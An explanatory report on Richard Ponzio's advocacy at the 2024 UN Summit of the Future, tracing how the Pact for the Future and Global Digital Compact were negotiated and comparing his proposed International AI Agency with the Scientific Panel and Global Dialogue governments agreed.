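# Richard Ponzio's Advocacy for the Summit of the Future and the Pact for the Future

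## The Summit of the Future and Ponzio's part in it

The Summit of the Future was a meeting of United Nations (UN) member states in New York on 22 and 23 September 2024. It focused on reforming how countries cooperate in fields from development finance and peacebuilding to artificial intelligence (AI). Governments adopted three linked texts: a broad agreement called the Pact for the Future, a Global Digital Compact on technology, and a Declaration on Future Generations. Richard Ponzio, who directs the Global Governance, Justice and Security Program at the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, was one of many people outside government who had tried to influence these texts. He wanted governments to use the summit to create new institutions, including a UN agency for AI and a stronger UN body for peacebuilding.

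### From the UN's 75th anniversary to the summit

On 21 September 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, governments marked the UN's 75th anniversary with a four-page declaration, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summit of the Future* (2024), an independent account of the meeting and its history. They acknowledged that the world's problems are interconnected and need stronger international cooperation, and they asked Secretary-General António Guterres for recommendations. He responded in September 2021 with a report, *Our Common Agenda*, in which he proposed a Summit of the Future to work on areas where international arrangements were, in his words, "nascent or require updating". He then developed the report's proposals in 11 policy briefs.

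At first the summit looked set for September 2023. Ponzio and his team planned on that date, and in June 2022 they published a set of twenty reform ideas under the title *Road to 2023* (Ponzio, Yusuf and colleagues, 2022). The title was out of date within three months. On 8 September 2022 governments fixed the summit for September 2024 in the UN General Assembly's *Modalities for the Summit of the Future* (2022), a resolution on how the meeting would run. (The General Assembly is the UN body in which all 193 member states have a seat.)

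Ponzio explained the delay in a 2023 interview with CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, titled *Global Governance*. Governments already had a summit planned for September 2023 on the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals they had set in 2015 to meet by 2030. Cuba, speaking for the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, argued repeatedly that a second summit with several sets of negotiations would draw attention, money and diplomats' time away from those goals. Countries with small missions in New York would feel the strain most. Governments gave no reason for the date in the resolution, but they insisted in it that the two summits be "well coordinated" and complementary, which fits Ponzio's interpretation.

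Governments took another year to settle what the summit would be about. On 1 September 2023, they agreed that the Pact would have five chapters, and that a digital compact and a declaration on future generations would become annexes if negotiators could agree on them, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *UNGA Decides on Elements for a Pact for the Future* (2023).

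### What governments adopted

The three texts form a single General Assembly resolution, 79/1, with the Pact as the main document and the other two as annexes. The table lists the governments that led the drafting of each text and the dates when member states will review progress.

| Text | Content | Drafting led by | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pact for the Future | 56 numbered Actions in five chapters | Germany and Namibia | Meeting of heads of state and government, 2028 |
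| Global Digital Compact | Five objectives: digital access, the digital economy, online safety and rights, data, and AI | Sweden and Zambia | High-level meeting, 2027 |
| Declaration on Future Generations | Principles, commitments and actions on behalf of people not yet born | Jamaica and the Netherlands | High-level meeting, 2028 |

The years come from the United Nations' *About the Pact*. In the texts themselves, governments specified the 82nd session of the General Assembly for the Compact and the 83rd for the Pact and the Declaration. Sessions are annual and open each September.

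None of the three texts is a treaty, and none creates new legal obligations for governments. Where they restate existing duties, such as those under the UN Charter, governments are bound by the earlier treaty. Russia's representative opposed the Pact, but he was right about its legal force. On the day of adoption, he told the Assembly that it was "simply a declaration, and a very vague one at that", and that new obligations could come only from separate negotiations between governments.

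Although the resolution is non-binding, governments used it to give the UN itself work to do. They asked the Secretary-General for reports and proposals, and an official told the same meeting that one group of these requests would cost an extra $1.5 million to $1.8 million in 2025. In the Compact, they also committed to set up a scientific panel on AI within the UN, and asked the Assembly's president to start the process. The United Nations counts 363 specific commitments across the three texts and assigns 261 of them to member states, so most of them depend on what each government chooses to do.

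The Pact's five chapters are of very unequal length, as the adopted text shows in the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024):

- sustainable development and financing for development (Actions 1–12)
- international peace and security (Actions 13–27)
- science, technology and innovation and digital cooperation (Actions 28–33)
- youth and future generations (Actions 34–37)
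- transforming global governance (Actions 38–56)

The last chapter has 19 of the 56 Actions and covers the UN's main institutions, so it matters most for Ponzio's proposals on UN reform. The Compact's fifth objective contains the main commitments on governing AI.

Each Action has a headline that begins "We will", usually followed by a paragraph of background and then a list of decisions under the words "We decide to". One idea Ponzio championed was the Biennial Summit, a meeting of leaders every two years to link the UN with international financial institutions such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Governments "note with appreciation" the initiative in the background paragraph of Action 48, but do not include it in the list of decisions.

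Action numbers changed between drafts of the Pact, so anyone comparing commentary from the summer of 2024 with the final text can match Actions more safely by subject than by number. The Biennial Summit was Action 51 in Revision 3, the draft of late August, and Action 50 in Revision 4, which circulated on 13 September as the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024). It became Action 48 in the adopted text, but the sentence on it kept its Revision 4 wording. The Action on strengthening the Peacebuilding Commission, the UN's advisory body on countries recovering from conflict, likewise went from 46 to 44.

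### How the texts came together

Two ambassadors usually lead negotiations at the UN. The General Assembly's president appoints them as co-facilitators, and for this summit governments required that one come from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-facilitators consult the other delegations, write a first full text known as the zero draft, collect objections, and issue numbered revisions until they think every delegation can accept the text.

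Antje Leendertse of Germany and Neville Gertze of Namibia were the co-facilitators for the Pact, Anna-Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia for the Compact, and Brian Wallace of Jamaica and Yoka Brandt of the Netherlands for the Declaration. The United Nations has published their letters to delegations, which give the timetable. The Pact's zero draft went out on 26 January 2024, and revisions followed in May, July, August and September. The Declaration's zero draft went out in March and the Compact's at the start of April.

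The co-facilitators invited people outside government to online consultations and asked them for written submissions, sometimes at short notice. A letter of 12 January 2024 gave them until 22 January to send views on the Declaration. These outside participants did not take part in the bargaining between delegations. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin described many difficult rounds behind closed doors, with the final drafts appearing only on the eve of the summit. A think tank with an idea for the Pact therefore needed a government or the co-facilitators to take it up.

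The last stage was the silence procedure. The co-facilitators send out a draft with a deadline, and the text counts as agreed if no delegation objects in time. An objection "breaks silence" and reopens the talks. IISD reported in *Silence Broken on Summit of the Future Outcomes, Talks Continue* (2024) that delegations broke silence on all three texts that summer, objecting to 20 paragraphs of the Declaration. According to Global Policy Forum (2024), a group that monitors the UN, some delegations still objected to parts of the Pact after its fifth revision. The disputed passages covered sovereign debt, development and climate finance, and whether richer countries' greater responsibility for climate action extends to sustainable development in general.

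Governments had promised in 2022 that the Pact would be "agreed in advance by consensus". The first dispute of the summit was over whether they had kept that promise, and it is recorded word for word in the UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024). Russia's representative said that delegations had never sat down together to negotiate the text paragraph by paragraph. He also proposed an amendment, on behalf of Russia, Belarus and Nicaragua, against interference in countries' internal affairs. The Republic of the Congo, on behalf of the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. Mexico's representative supported the motion, saying that delegations had held many rounds of negotiations and that this was the best result possible. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, including China's. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes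 without a vote.

Consensus here means that nobody forced a vote on the text as a whole. Governments could still disagree with parts of it, and Global Policy Forum noted that both Russia and Argentina distanced themselves from the Pact's commitments in later speeches. The procedure also tends to favor cautious wording, since any delegation can hold up a draft until a phrase it dislikes is weakened or removed. A proposal for a new institution with its own budget and powers is easy to weaken or block this way.

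### Ponzio's work before the summit

Ponzio came to UN reform from peacebuilding, the work of helping countries avoid a return to war. According to his Doha Forum speaker biography, *Dr. Richard Ponzio*, he held senior peacebuilding posts for the UN and the US State Department in New York, Washington, Afghanistan, Bosnia, Kosovo, Pakistan, Sierra Leone and the Solomon Islands. From 2014 to 2016 he directed the Commission on Global Security, Justice and Governance. It is usually called the Albright-Gambari Commission after its co-chairs, former US secretary of state Madeleine Albright and former Nigerian foreign minister Ibrahim Gambari.

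The Commission published its report, *Confronting the Crisis of Global Governance*, in June 2015. Its central idea was "just security", which holds that a solution to a global problem will last only if it deals with both security and justice, "without privileging one over the other". *Just Security and Global Governance* (Durch, Larik and Ponzio, 2025) still uses the example of the UN Security Council, which has less legitimacy to keep the peace the more unrepresentative (and so unjust) it appears.

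In its 2015 report, the Commission also called for a World Conference on Global Institutions. Gambari recalled this in the foreword to the 2022 Stimson report by Ponzio and colleagues, and presented Guterres's proposal for a summit as a similar idea. Ponzio was therefore working toward a meeting of this kind six years before the Secretary-General proposed one, though this does not show that Guterres took the idea from the Commission.

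At Stimson, Ponzio runs the program that carried on the Commission's work. Qatar was a funder, and the 2022 report acknowledges its "generous financial support". He also co-directs the Global Governance Innovation Network, which Stimson launched in 2021 with Leiden University, the Brazilian think tank Plataforma CIPÓ and the Academic Council on the United Nations System, an association of scholars. The network commissions research and holds policy discussions in different regions. It was also a founding partner of the Coalition for the UN We Need, an alliance of civil society groups that campaigned on the summit. The same proposal could therefore reach diplomats under Ponzio's own name, as Stimson research or as a coalition's position.

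### Why he thought the summit mattered

In the CIVICUS interview, Ponzio called the summit a "once-in-a-generation" chance. He said governments had last looked at the whole UN system in a single meeting in 2005, at the UN's 60th anniversary summit. By his account, they failed then on Security Council reform and disarmament, but they created the Peacebuilding Commission, along with a fund and an office to support it. They also endorsed the Responsibility to Protect, the principle that other countries should act when a state fails to protect its people from mass atrocities, and replaced a weak human rights commission with the Human Rights Council, which regularly examines every country's record. He hoped the 2024 summit would also create institutions like the commission and the council.

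He also had an answer for governments that saw the summit as a distraction from the development goals. At their 2023 summit on the goals, leaders had agreed a fairly brief statement acknowledging gaps in global governance that were slowing progress. He thought the Summit of the Future was the place to fill them. This is a reasonable reply to the worry about priorities, but it helps less with the workload of a mission with a handful of diplomats, which has to staff two sets of negotiations however well their subjects fit together.

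Ponzio complained that diplomats preparing for the summit had spent most of a year on how many negotiating tracks to have and how ambitious each should be, and had put off the substance. He wanted governments to gather around a small number of ambitious reforms that people would remember the summit for. "Otherwise, what's the point of holding it?" he asked. He named five reforms, one for each chapter of the Pact. For the chapter on science and technology, he chose an international agency for AI.

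## How Ponzio took his proposals to governments

Ponzio had no seat in the negotiations, so he needed diplomats to take up his ideas. From January 2022 until the summit, he and his colleagues promoted them through online consultations, conferences, yearly reports and a written submission to the co-facilitators. Some diplomats attended the events, but scholars and campaigners usually outnumbered them. His best-documented contacts with Germany and Namibia, the two governments that led work on the Pact, took place after it was adopted.

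### Consultations and conferences, 2022

The first step was a four-week online consultation in January and February 2022. Nudhara Yusuf, Ponzio's colleague at Stimson who helped run the Global Governance Innovation Network, reports in *Global Governance Innovation* (2022) that more than 80 people took part. Ponzio was one of four people who guided the first half, which covered which of the 90 proposals in *Our Common Agenda* mattered most and what Guterres had left out. The 26 named respondents came mainly from think tanks, universities and campaign groups.

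The second half was about lobbying. Participants suggested asking each country's UN mission which proposals it supported or disliked, then offering it ideas to rally behind. They also wanted contacts in the offices of the Secretary-General and the General Assembly's president, and influential people in as many countries as possible to write to their foreign ministers.

On 1 and 2 March, more than 100 people met in Washington and online for a policy dialogue. Ponzio moderated the opening session, and the agenda in the Global Governance Innovation Network's *Global Policy Dialogue on Global Governance Innovation* (2022) lists the UN ambassadors of Nigeria, Qatar, Sweden, South Korea and Spain as speakers. Participants produced 20 recommendations, 11 building on *Our Common Agenda* and nine going beyond it. The list includes the Biennial Summit as one of Guterres's ideas, but not a UN agency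 for AI or a Peacebuilding Council, which Ponzio later pushed hard for.

Nobody from the German or Namibian mission appears among the participants. Sweden's ambassador, Anna-Karin Eneström, later co-led the drafting of the Global Digital Compact, but she spoke six months before governments set the summit's date. The organizers' summary of her session covers human rights, climate and the pandemic, and does not mention AI.

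A lunch meeting at the same event may have mattered more. Guterres had appointed a High-Level Advisory Board to recommend reforms, and two of its support staff came to collect ideas for its coming meetings. This gave Stimson an indirect route to governments, which would expect to consider the board's advice.

The network and the Coalition for the UN We Need held a side event in New York on 22 September 2022, two weeks after governments set the summit's date. Global Governance Innovation Network's *Making the Most of the 2024 Summit of the Future* (2022) lists the speakers, who included Prince Albert II of Monaco and Christopher Lu, a US representative to the UN, but not Ponzio. Ibrahim Gambari, co-chair of the commission Ponzio had directed, asked for a Peacebuilding Council with a new "Peacebuilding Audit" to spot early signs of conflict. One of the two moderators, former Slovenian president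 Danilo Türk, sat on the Advisory Board.

At the event, the Coalition and the network also promoted a Global Futures Forum in March 2023 and the People's Pact for the Future, a set of proposals that civil society groups worked on for nearly two years.

### Yearly reports and the written submission

In June 2023 Ponzio's team began publishing a yearly *Global Governance Innovation Report*. The first covered peace, security and humanitarian action, and the second, published in June 2024, covered the world economy. Ponzio and Yusuf (2024) said openly in *Global Governance Innovation Report 2024* that they wanted more ambition in the summit negotiations. The reports are good evidence of what Ponzio and his co-authors wanted and when, but weak evidence that any negotiator read them.

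The clearest act of lobbying was the Stimson Center's submission for the Pact's zero draft, which lists Ponzio as the contact. The submission is undated, but Stimson wrote it between May and December 2023. It describes an Advisory Board report of April 2023 as coming out "this past April", and the co-facilitators' invitation closed on 31 December 2023, according to the United Nations' *Pact for the Future Zero Draft*. Stimson probably wrote it near the end of that period, since it refers to the summit as "this September's".

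Stimson followed the Pact's five chapters and put at least one new institution or office in each of the first four. It asked for:

- a Biennial Summit, with a small secretariat led by the UN's Deputy Secretary-General
- a 32-member Peacebuilding Council, and a force of 500 civilian experts and 50 senior mediators for crises
- an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, supported by an expert panel
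- an Earth Stewardship Council for shared resources such as the oceans, and a special envoy for future generations

For the fifth chapter it proposed changes to international finance, including more than $100 billion in extra lending capacity for development banks.

Some of this was shrewd. Stimson told the co-facilitators that the Pact needed "only an initial endorsement" of the Peacebuilding Council, because governments could work out the details in a review already planned for 2025, and that they could create the council without amending the UN Charter. But Stimson mostly sent arguments for its proposals and very little text in the style of a UN agreement, so drafters who liked an idea would still have had to write the wording themselves.

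Ponzio's proposals faced heavy competition, as civil society groups, academics and companies sent nearly 500 contributions (IISD, 2024). Governments sent more than 80, totalling about 620 pages. In the United Nations' *Presentation of the Zero Draft of the Pact for the Future* (2024), the co-facilitators told delegations that the government contributions had "been the basis for the zero draft". IISD reported that the contributions from outside government "also informed" it.

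### What Stimson and the Coalition each asked for

The Coalition for the UN We Need sent its own submission. According to *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), Ponzio sits on the Coalition's steering committee, so some overlap between the submissions is unsurprising. The table compares the main requests.

| Subject | Stimson Center | Coalition for the UN We Need |
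|---|---|---|
| World economy | Biennial Summit | Biennial summit |
| International Monetary Fund reserve assets | Issue them more often and on a larger scale | Expand them for debt relief and global public goods |
| Future generations | Special envoy | Envoy or similar institution |
| UN Charter | Review conference focused on the Security Council | Review conference under Article 109 |
| Environment | Earth Stewardship Council | Earth Governance Regulatory Body |
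| Crisis response | 500 civilian experts and 50 senior mediators | UN Emergency Peace Service |
| Peacebuilding | Peacebuilding Council | No equivalent |
| Technology | AI agency and expert panel | UN Department of Digital Governance |
| Public participation | No equivalent | UN Parliamentary Assembly and World Citizens' Initiative |

The first four rows are close matches. On the environment and crisis response, the two groups saw similar gaps but proposed different bodies to fill them. Only Stimson proposed the Peacebuilding Council and the AI agency, so these are easier to link to Ponzio if anything like them appears in a draft, but the Coalition's submission did not support them.

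### Nairobi and the last months before the summit

On 9 and 10 May 2024, Yusuf co-chaired a UN civil society conference in Nairobi in support of the summit. In *A Tale of Two Summits*, Watt and Fields (2025) count 2,158 civil society representatives and 317 officials from governments, the UN and other international organizations. The Stimson Center (2024) gives a higher total of over 3,000 people and counts all 317 officials as representatives of member states.

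The main product was a set of "ImPact Coalitions", groups of campaigners, officials and businesses that each took up one issue, such as AI, peacebuilding or financial reform. There were 20 at first and 23 by later counts. In *2024 Summit of the Future*, Ponzio and Yusuf (2024) hoped the coalitions would become a "support system" for the diplomats negotiating in New York and then help carry out what governments agreed.

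The Nairobi conference was poorly timed to influence the Pact's text. Surasky (2024), in *Pact for the Future Rev-2 (Part 2)*, dates Revision 1 to 14 May, four days after the conference closed, and Revision 2 to 17 July. So Revision 2 was the first draft in which the co-facilitators could realistically have used much from the conference. That July, the conference's co-chairs presented governments with an open letter calling for strong arrangements to follow up on the Pact.

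Ponzio and Yusuf listed five major initiatives taking shape in the negotiations on Revision 1. One was the Biennial Summit, which they wanted governments to hold during the General Assembly's high-level week in September. The list included neither the AI agency nor the Peacebuilding Council, though Ponzio and Yusuf still hoped for upgrades to the Peacebuilding Commission. They observed that the co-facilitators favored wording that several delegations supported.

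In June Ponzio co-chaired a session on the UN and the G20, the group of major economies, at an academic conference in Tokyo. Participants again called for a Biennial Summit, this time with a "cost-neutral" secretariat, which answered an obvious objection about cost. The session helped refine the proposal, but there is little sign that it reached negotiators. The four lead speakers listed in the Global Governance Innovation Network's *Global Policy Dialogue on Advancing Human Security* (2024) all had academic posts or ties.

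Shortly before the summit, Stimson published an informal question-and-answer commentary on Revision 3 for the general public. It is written in the first person, apparently by Yusuf, so its views should not be attributed to Ponzio. The author reported that some governments had objected to more than 80 paragraphs of the Pact, and that the talks had gone from open to closed.

### Contacts with the co-facilitators and limits on access

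Little is documented about Ponzio's dealings with the Pact's co-facilitators, Antje Leendertse and Neville Gertze, before September 2024. He sent them a submission in response to their public invitation. They held regular briefings for civil society and took part in the Nairobi conference, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. None of these accounts describes a meeting between Ponzio and the co-facilitators, or a reply from either to his proposals. They may have spoken privately, as think tanks and diplomats often do, but this evidence is not enough to show that he shaped the drafts through personal access.

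Watt and Fields write that civil society groups had limited official access to the negotiations throughout, and that visa restrictions and travel costs kept some people away. The Coalition had asked for a civil society speaker and a youth speaker directly after governments in every negotiation. Heba Aly, a senior adviser to the Coalition, complained afterwards that civil society had not been allowed to take part. More than 10,000 representatives came to New York for the "Action Days" just before the summit, when it was too late to change the texts.

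### How the negotiation ended

Ponzio writes in *The UN's New Pact for the Future* that a growing number of diplomats wanted to settle the text in mid-July, when the co-facilitators presented Revision 2. Settling it took two more months. He counts four further revisions, but Global Policy UN Watch, in *Down to the wire* (2024), counts five in total, which would leave three after Revision 2. He may be counting the adopted text as a revision.

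Ponzio blames much of the delay on Pakistan and Cuba, which led a bloc calling itself the "Like-Minded Group", and at times on Russia. By his account, these governments saw the summit as a distraction and an infringement on their sovereignty, and worked to weaken commitments on human rights and climate. Ponzio is an advocate describing his opponents, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's independent account does not single out the group. IISD reported that on 9 September the Declaration's co-facilitators sent out their final text while admitting that several paragraphs still lacked consensus.

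Governments negotiated the last deals among themselves, on subjects that had little to do with most of Ponzio's proposals. He quotes Uganda's ambassador, who chaired the main bloc of developing countries, as saying on 20 September that the bloc had made gains on debt and on richer countries' greater responsibilities.

Russia's amendment on the opening day would have stated that the UN "shall not intervene" in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, which is close to a principle already in the UN Charter. Ponzio thought this called into question whether the Pact could legitimately cover its subjects at all. He writes that a large majority rejected the amendment, although strictly the vote was only to take no action on it. Only Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria sided with Russia. Several members of the Like-Minded Group abstained, even though they had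 resisted parts of the Pact.

### Closer contact after the summit

Four days after the adoption, Ponzio moderated a roundtable in New York on carrying out the agreements. The Global Governance Innovation Network's *Taking the Summit of the Future Agenda Forward* (2024) lists a director from Germany's foreign ministry and a first secretary from Namibia's mission among the government participants. In November 2024 the network held a retreat outside New York that led to the Pact Innovation Forum, an informal group of governments, researchers and campaigners that want the Pact carried out. Its two main products are a set of tools for monitoring progress and a "Pact Innovation Plan" of research and practical options for governments.

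The strongest evidence of cooperation is a meeting at Germany's UN mission on 27 February 2025, which Ponzio moderated with a German diplomat, Cornelia Jarasch. Diplomats from 32 missions attended, including those of all six governments that had led the drafting of the Pact and its annexes, according to the Global Governance Innovation Network's *Informal Expert Level Roundtable on a Pact Innovation Plan* (2025). The network wanted to know what help they needed. Participants asked for something practical that would not add to the mass of information they already had. They also advised paying more attention to the preparations for big meetings, because the meetings themselves are often too late for new ideas.

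The Global Governance Innovation Network's *Pact Innovation Forum* lists two later meetings with similar support. In July 2025, 16 national missions and the European Union co-sponsored a roundtable for ambassadors. In March 2026, nine missions co-hosted a lunch on the plan's second edition. Germany and Namibia were among the sponsors both times.

Only sponsorship is documented for these two meetings. According to the forum's concept note, Global Governance Innovation Network's *Pact Innovation Forum* (2025), joining carries "no formal policy, operational, or financial obligations". The sponsors evidently found the network useful for following up on the Pact, but this does not mean that they supported Ponzio's more ambitious proposals or that he had the same access while they were drafting the Pact.

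### How to judge his influence

Attendance lists cannot settle whether Ponzio changed the agreements. A better test is to take each proposal separately and ask three things about it.

Guterres called for a Biennial Summit in September 2021, so Stimson's requests from 2022 onward cannot show that the idea began at Stimson. Only earlier publications could show that. In its submission, Stimson also cited the Advisory Board's backing for a Peacebuilding Council. Gambari had argued for one in front of a Board member seven months before the Board reported, so Stimson's own lobbying may have contributed to the endorsement, though nothing in these records proves it.

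If many groups made the same proposal, a matching line in the Pact is weak evidence that any one of them influenced it. The Coalition, for example, also wanted a biennial summit. The proposal for a 32-member Peacebuilding Council with its own audit is much more specific, so a close match would be stronger evidence.

An unusual phrase or design feature that appears in a revision soon after Ponzio proposed it would be the best available evidence that he influenced the draft. The lack of one is less conclusive, because a sympathetic government could have put forward the same idea in its own words.

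## The proposed AI agency and what governments agreed on technology

Ponzio's main request on technology was a UN agency for AI, which he and his co-authors called the International Artificial Intelligence Agency, or IA2. Governments did not create it. In the Global Digital Compact, they agreed to set up a scientific panel and a discussion forum, but gave neither body the job of checking what AI companies do.

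### What the agency would do

Ponzio and three co-authors set out the idea for an AI agency in the Stimson Center's *Future of International Cooperation Report 2023*. They argued that companies were setting the agenda for AI governance because governments lacked the money and expertise to keep up. They wanted the agency to help run a global framework in which governments would agree on common principles, set safeguards backed by monitoring and audits, and help poorer countries use AI for development.

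The authors gave the agency five functions. In its submission for the Pact's zero draft, the Stimson Center merged the last two, leaving four:

- raise the profile of AI regulation and find money for it
- advise the General Assembly and the Security Council on AI and cyber issues
- monitor AI companies' safeguards and report on whether they comply with international rules
- coordinate the work of governments and regional bodies, and share knowledge among them

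UN bodies already promote, advise and coordinate in many fields, so the agency's new function would be monitoring companies. That would depend on rules that governments had not yet written. In its submission, Stimson referred to "an emerging international regulatory framework", but did not say who would finish it, whether companies would have to admit inspectors, or what would happen to a company that failed to comply. The agency could report on companies, but Stimson did not ask for it to license or punish them.

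Stimson also wanted an expert panel to support the agency, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The panel's members would include leading AI researchers, some of whom had warned about AI's dangers, and people from the industry. They would write full reports and also answer policymakers' technical questions quickly. Stimson thought this was necessary because governments, and the agency itself, would know much less about the technology than the companies. Industry members would help close that gap, but they could also have a stake in the panel's conclusions. Stimson did not discuss this risk when it described the panel.

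### The nuclear comparison

In June 2023, Guterres suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as a model for a UN office on AI. Ponzio and his co-authors later took up the model but wanted a full agency, because they thought a small office might lack the capacity and authority to coordinate others.

They acknowledged that the comparison with the IAEA has limits. Nuclear inspectors look for materials that give off radiation, in buildings where they can install cameras and sensors, and they usually know if someone has blocked their equipment. AI has no clear physical marker, so developers who break the rules are much harder to detect. The IAEA also has the clear task of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas it is far more debatable which AI systems governments should try to contain. Even with full access, inspectors would face the "black-box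 problem" of seeing what a system produces without fully understanding how it does so.

These weaknesses matter most for monitoring and hardly affect the agency's other functions. The Stimson Center's *Future of International Cooperation Report 2024*, published in the month of the summit, offered a partial answer by adding two tasks: monitoring the computing power used for AI and keeping a registry of AI chips. Chips are physical goods, so inspectors could count them. A registry could help show who is able to train a large model, but not whether the model is safe. The report did not explain who would have to register chips, and it repeated most of the earlier caveats. The new tasks also came too late to influence the Compact, whose third revision already included the panel and the forum.

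### What governments agreed instead

The Compact's commitments on AI are in its fifth objective, which the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reproduces in *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*. Governments agreed to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI "to promote scientific understanding through evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments". They also agreed to "initiate, within the United Nations, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance" for governments and other participants. The table compares these commitments with Stimson's requests.

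| Stimson's request | Nearest commitment in the Compact | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Profile and money for AI regulation | A UN forum for the subject, but no task of raising money for either new body | Partial |
| Advice to the General Assembly and Security Council | Scientific assessments by the Panel | Partial |
| Monitoring of companies' safeguards | A general promise to promote transparency, accountability and human oversight | None |
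| Coordination and knowledge-sharing | The Dialogue, and help for developing countries to build capacity | Close |
| Expert panel | The Scientific Panel | Close |

Governments promised to promote good practice but did not name anyone to monitor it. The Panel can assess evidence about a risk, but the Compact gives it no right to demand a company's test results.

The expert panel is the closest match, though this is weak evidence of Stimson's influence. The IPCC was an obvious model, and the Panel's mandate lacks the distinctive features of Stimson's version, which would have covered cyber-technology as well as AI, included industry figures and served an agency. Stimson described a more direct link in its 2024 report, writing that members of the AI coalition formed at the Nairobi civil society conference had "actively contributed" to consultations on the Panel. It did not say what they had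 proposed or whether negotiators used it.

### Ponzio's verdict and the 118 countries

Days after the summit, Ponzio wrote that the Compact "steers clear of far-reaching regulatory enterprises" such as a body modeled on the IAEA. In *Key Trends and Takeaways* (2024), a Just Security podcast about that September's meetings at the UN, he said the international community was "not ready" for new bodies of that kind but might need to consider them before long. He called the Panel a "critical first step" and expected it to emerge within 12 months.

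Ponzio valued the Dialogue mainly for the countries it could bring in. He wrote that 118 countries could "finally engage" in international deliberations on AI. On the podcast, he credited the figure to the expert advisory body that Secretary-General Guterres had convened to recommend how the world should govern AI. A United Nations press release on the body's final report confirms that 118 of the 193 member states had joined none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives, while seven had joined all of them.

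According to slides published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the analysts took a sample of seven initiatives, including the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and those of the G20, and checked which governments had signed each one. The members of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) had signed all seven. Ponzio described these countries on the podcast as the "seven most powerful countries", which is wrong, since China is not among them.

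The figure of 118 governments covers only initiatives with limited membership, and the analysts did not count a country as taking part solely because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union. All 193 UN members had adopted UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics, as the Stimson Center noted in 2023, so the 118 had not been excluded from every international agreement on AI. Nine of them were also among the top 60 AI nations. The Dialogue gives these governments a useful place to speak but no control over companies based elsewhere.

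### Weaker commitments on technology transfer and military AI

Ponzio was openly disappointed that negotiators had removed an Action on technology transfer from the Pact. He said the Action, number 32 in Revision 3, would have helped developing countries obtain important technologies while protecting intellectual property. In the adopted text, Action 32 is about Indigenous, traditional and local knowledge, as the United Nations' *Science, technology and innovation and digital cooperation* shows. Ponzio did not say which governments had wanted the earlier Action removed.

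Developing countries lost an Action devoted to technology transfer, but governments kept the broader commitment to build scientific capacity in those countries. In Revision 3, that commitment was a separate Action 31, which included support for technology transfer. It became Action 29.

This mattered to Stimson because the center had its own plan for sharing green technology. In the 2024 report, Ponzio and his co-authors proposed a licensing facility within the Green Climate Fund, a UN-backed source of climate finance. Patent holders would transfer licenses to the fund, which would offer them to developing countries at subsidized rates. The authors acknowledged that producers tend to see intellectual property rights as a reason to innovate, while developing countries often see them as a barrier.

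The Stimson Center compared the drafts and found that they also grew weaker on military AI. The zero draft would have committed governments to develop "norms, rules and principles" for its design and use. In Revision 1, they would have asked the Secretary-General for options for a mechanism to hold states to agreed standards of behavior. By Revision 3, they were promising only to "identify and address" the risks of military AI and find ways to use its opportunities.

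After the summit, negotiators narrowed the scope further by limiting the Panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain" in a July 2025 draft of the resolution setting them up, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025). Ponzio and his co-authors wanted their agency to advise the Security Council on AI, so this limit left out a large part of the agency's intended work.

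### The argument over a new agency

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, the expert group which Guterres had convened, preferred a smaller body to a new agency. Its final report proposed an AI office within the UN Secretariat and discussed an agency only near the end, under the heading "An international AI agency?" The UN described the group's proposals in its press release as including "light institutional mechanisms". Governments can agree on these more easily because they don't first have to settle what companies must do or who may inspect them.

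Speaking about UN reform in general, Viola Gienger, an editor at Just Security, told Ponzio on the podcast that the summit's results sounded like "a lot of process" and yet another UN institution, and asked what would concretely change. Ponzio replied that problems such as climate change and AI need a UN that can connect countries that have knowledge and money with those that lack them. His argument supports involving the UN, but it does not show that the UN needs a new agency.

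He made a more specific case in *Embracing the Innovation Imperative*, published by IPS on 6 August 2025. He wrote it with Mubarak Al-Kuwari of the Doha Forum and Mohamed Ali Chihi of the Global Institute for Strategic Research, a Qatari think tank. They proposed making the Scientific Panel a subsidiary of an IA2, which would give the panel administrative support. They argued that a scientific panel needs a policy body to use its findings, or its work may have little effect. The agency would also coordinate AI expertise across the UN.

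They also wanted a public-private partnership, the AI Frontier Collaborative, to widen access to advanced AI. Stimson had described the partnership in 2024 as a way to pool money, acquire or develop AI systems, and distribute them to countries that need them. Stimson modeled it partly on Gavi, the international vaccine alliance.

The three authors were right that someone has to act on the Panel's findings, but this need not be an agency. Governments can discuss the findings in the Dialogue, and the UN's Office of Digital and Emerging Technologies, created since the summit, already does some of the coordinating. The better argument for an agency is that nobody at the UN monitors AI companies, which the authors mentioned in only part of a sentence.

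They also left out the main political obstacle, which is that an agency could do little monitoring without the cooperation of the countries where the leading companies are based. In their 2023 report, Ponzio and his co-authors had warned of a "severe risk" that the United States and China would act alone or compete instead of compromising.

The article came very late in the negotiations. According to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, organizations had until 21 February 2025 to submit their views, and by mid-July negotiators were on their fourth revision. But Stimson had already proposed placing the Panel under an IA2 in September 2024, so diplomats had had almost a year to consider the idea.

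### The Panel and the Dialogue since the summit

Negotiations on the two bodies, led by Spain and Costa Rica, began in January 2025. On 26 August governments adopted the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Mishra and Manger (2025) reported in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* that the resolution was adopted without a vote. They called it a "timely and substantive step" at a time when governments seldom reached consensus.

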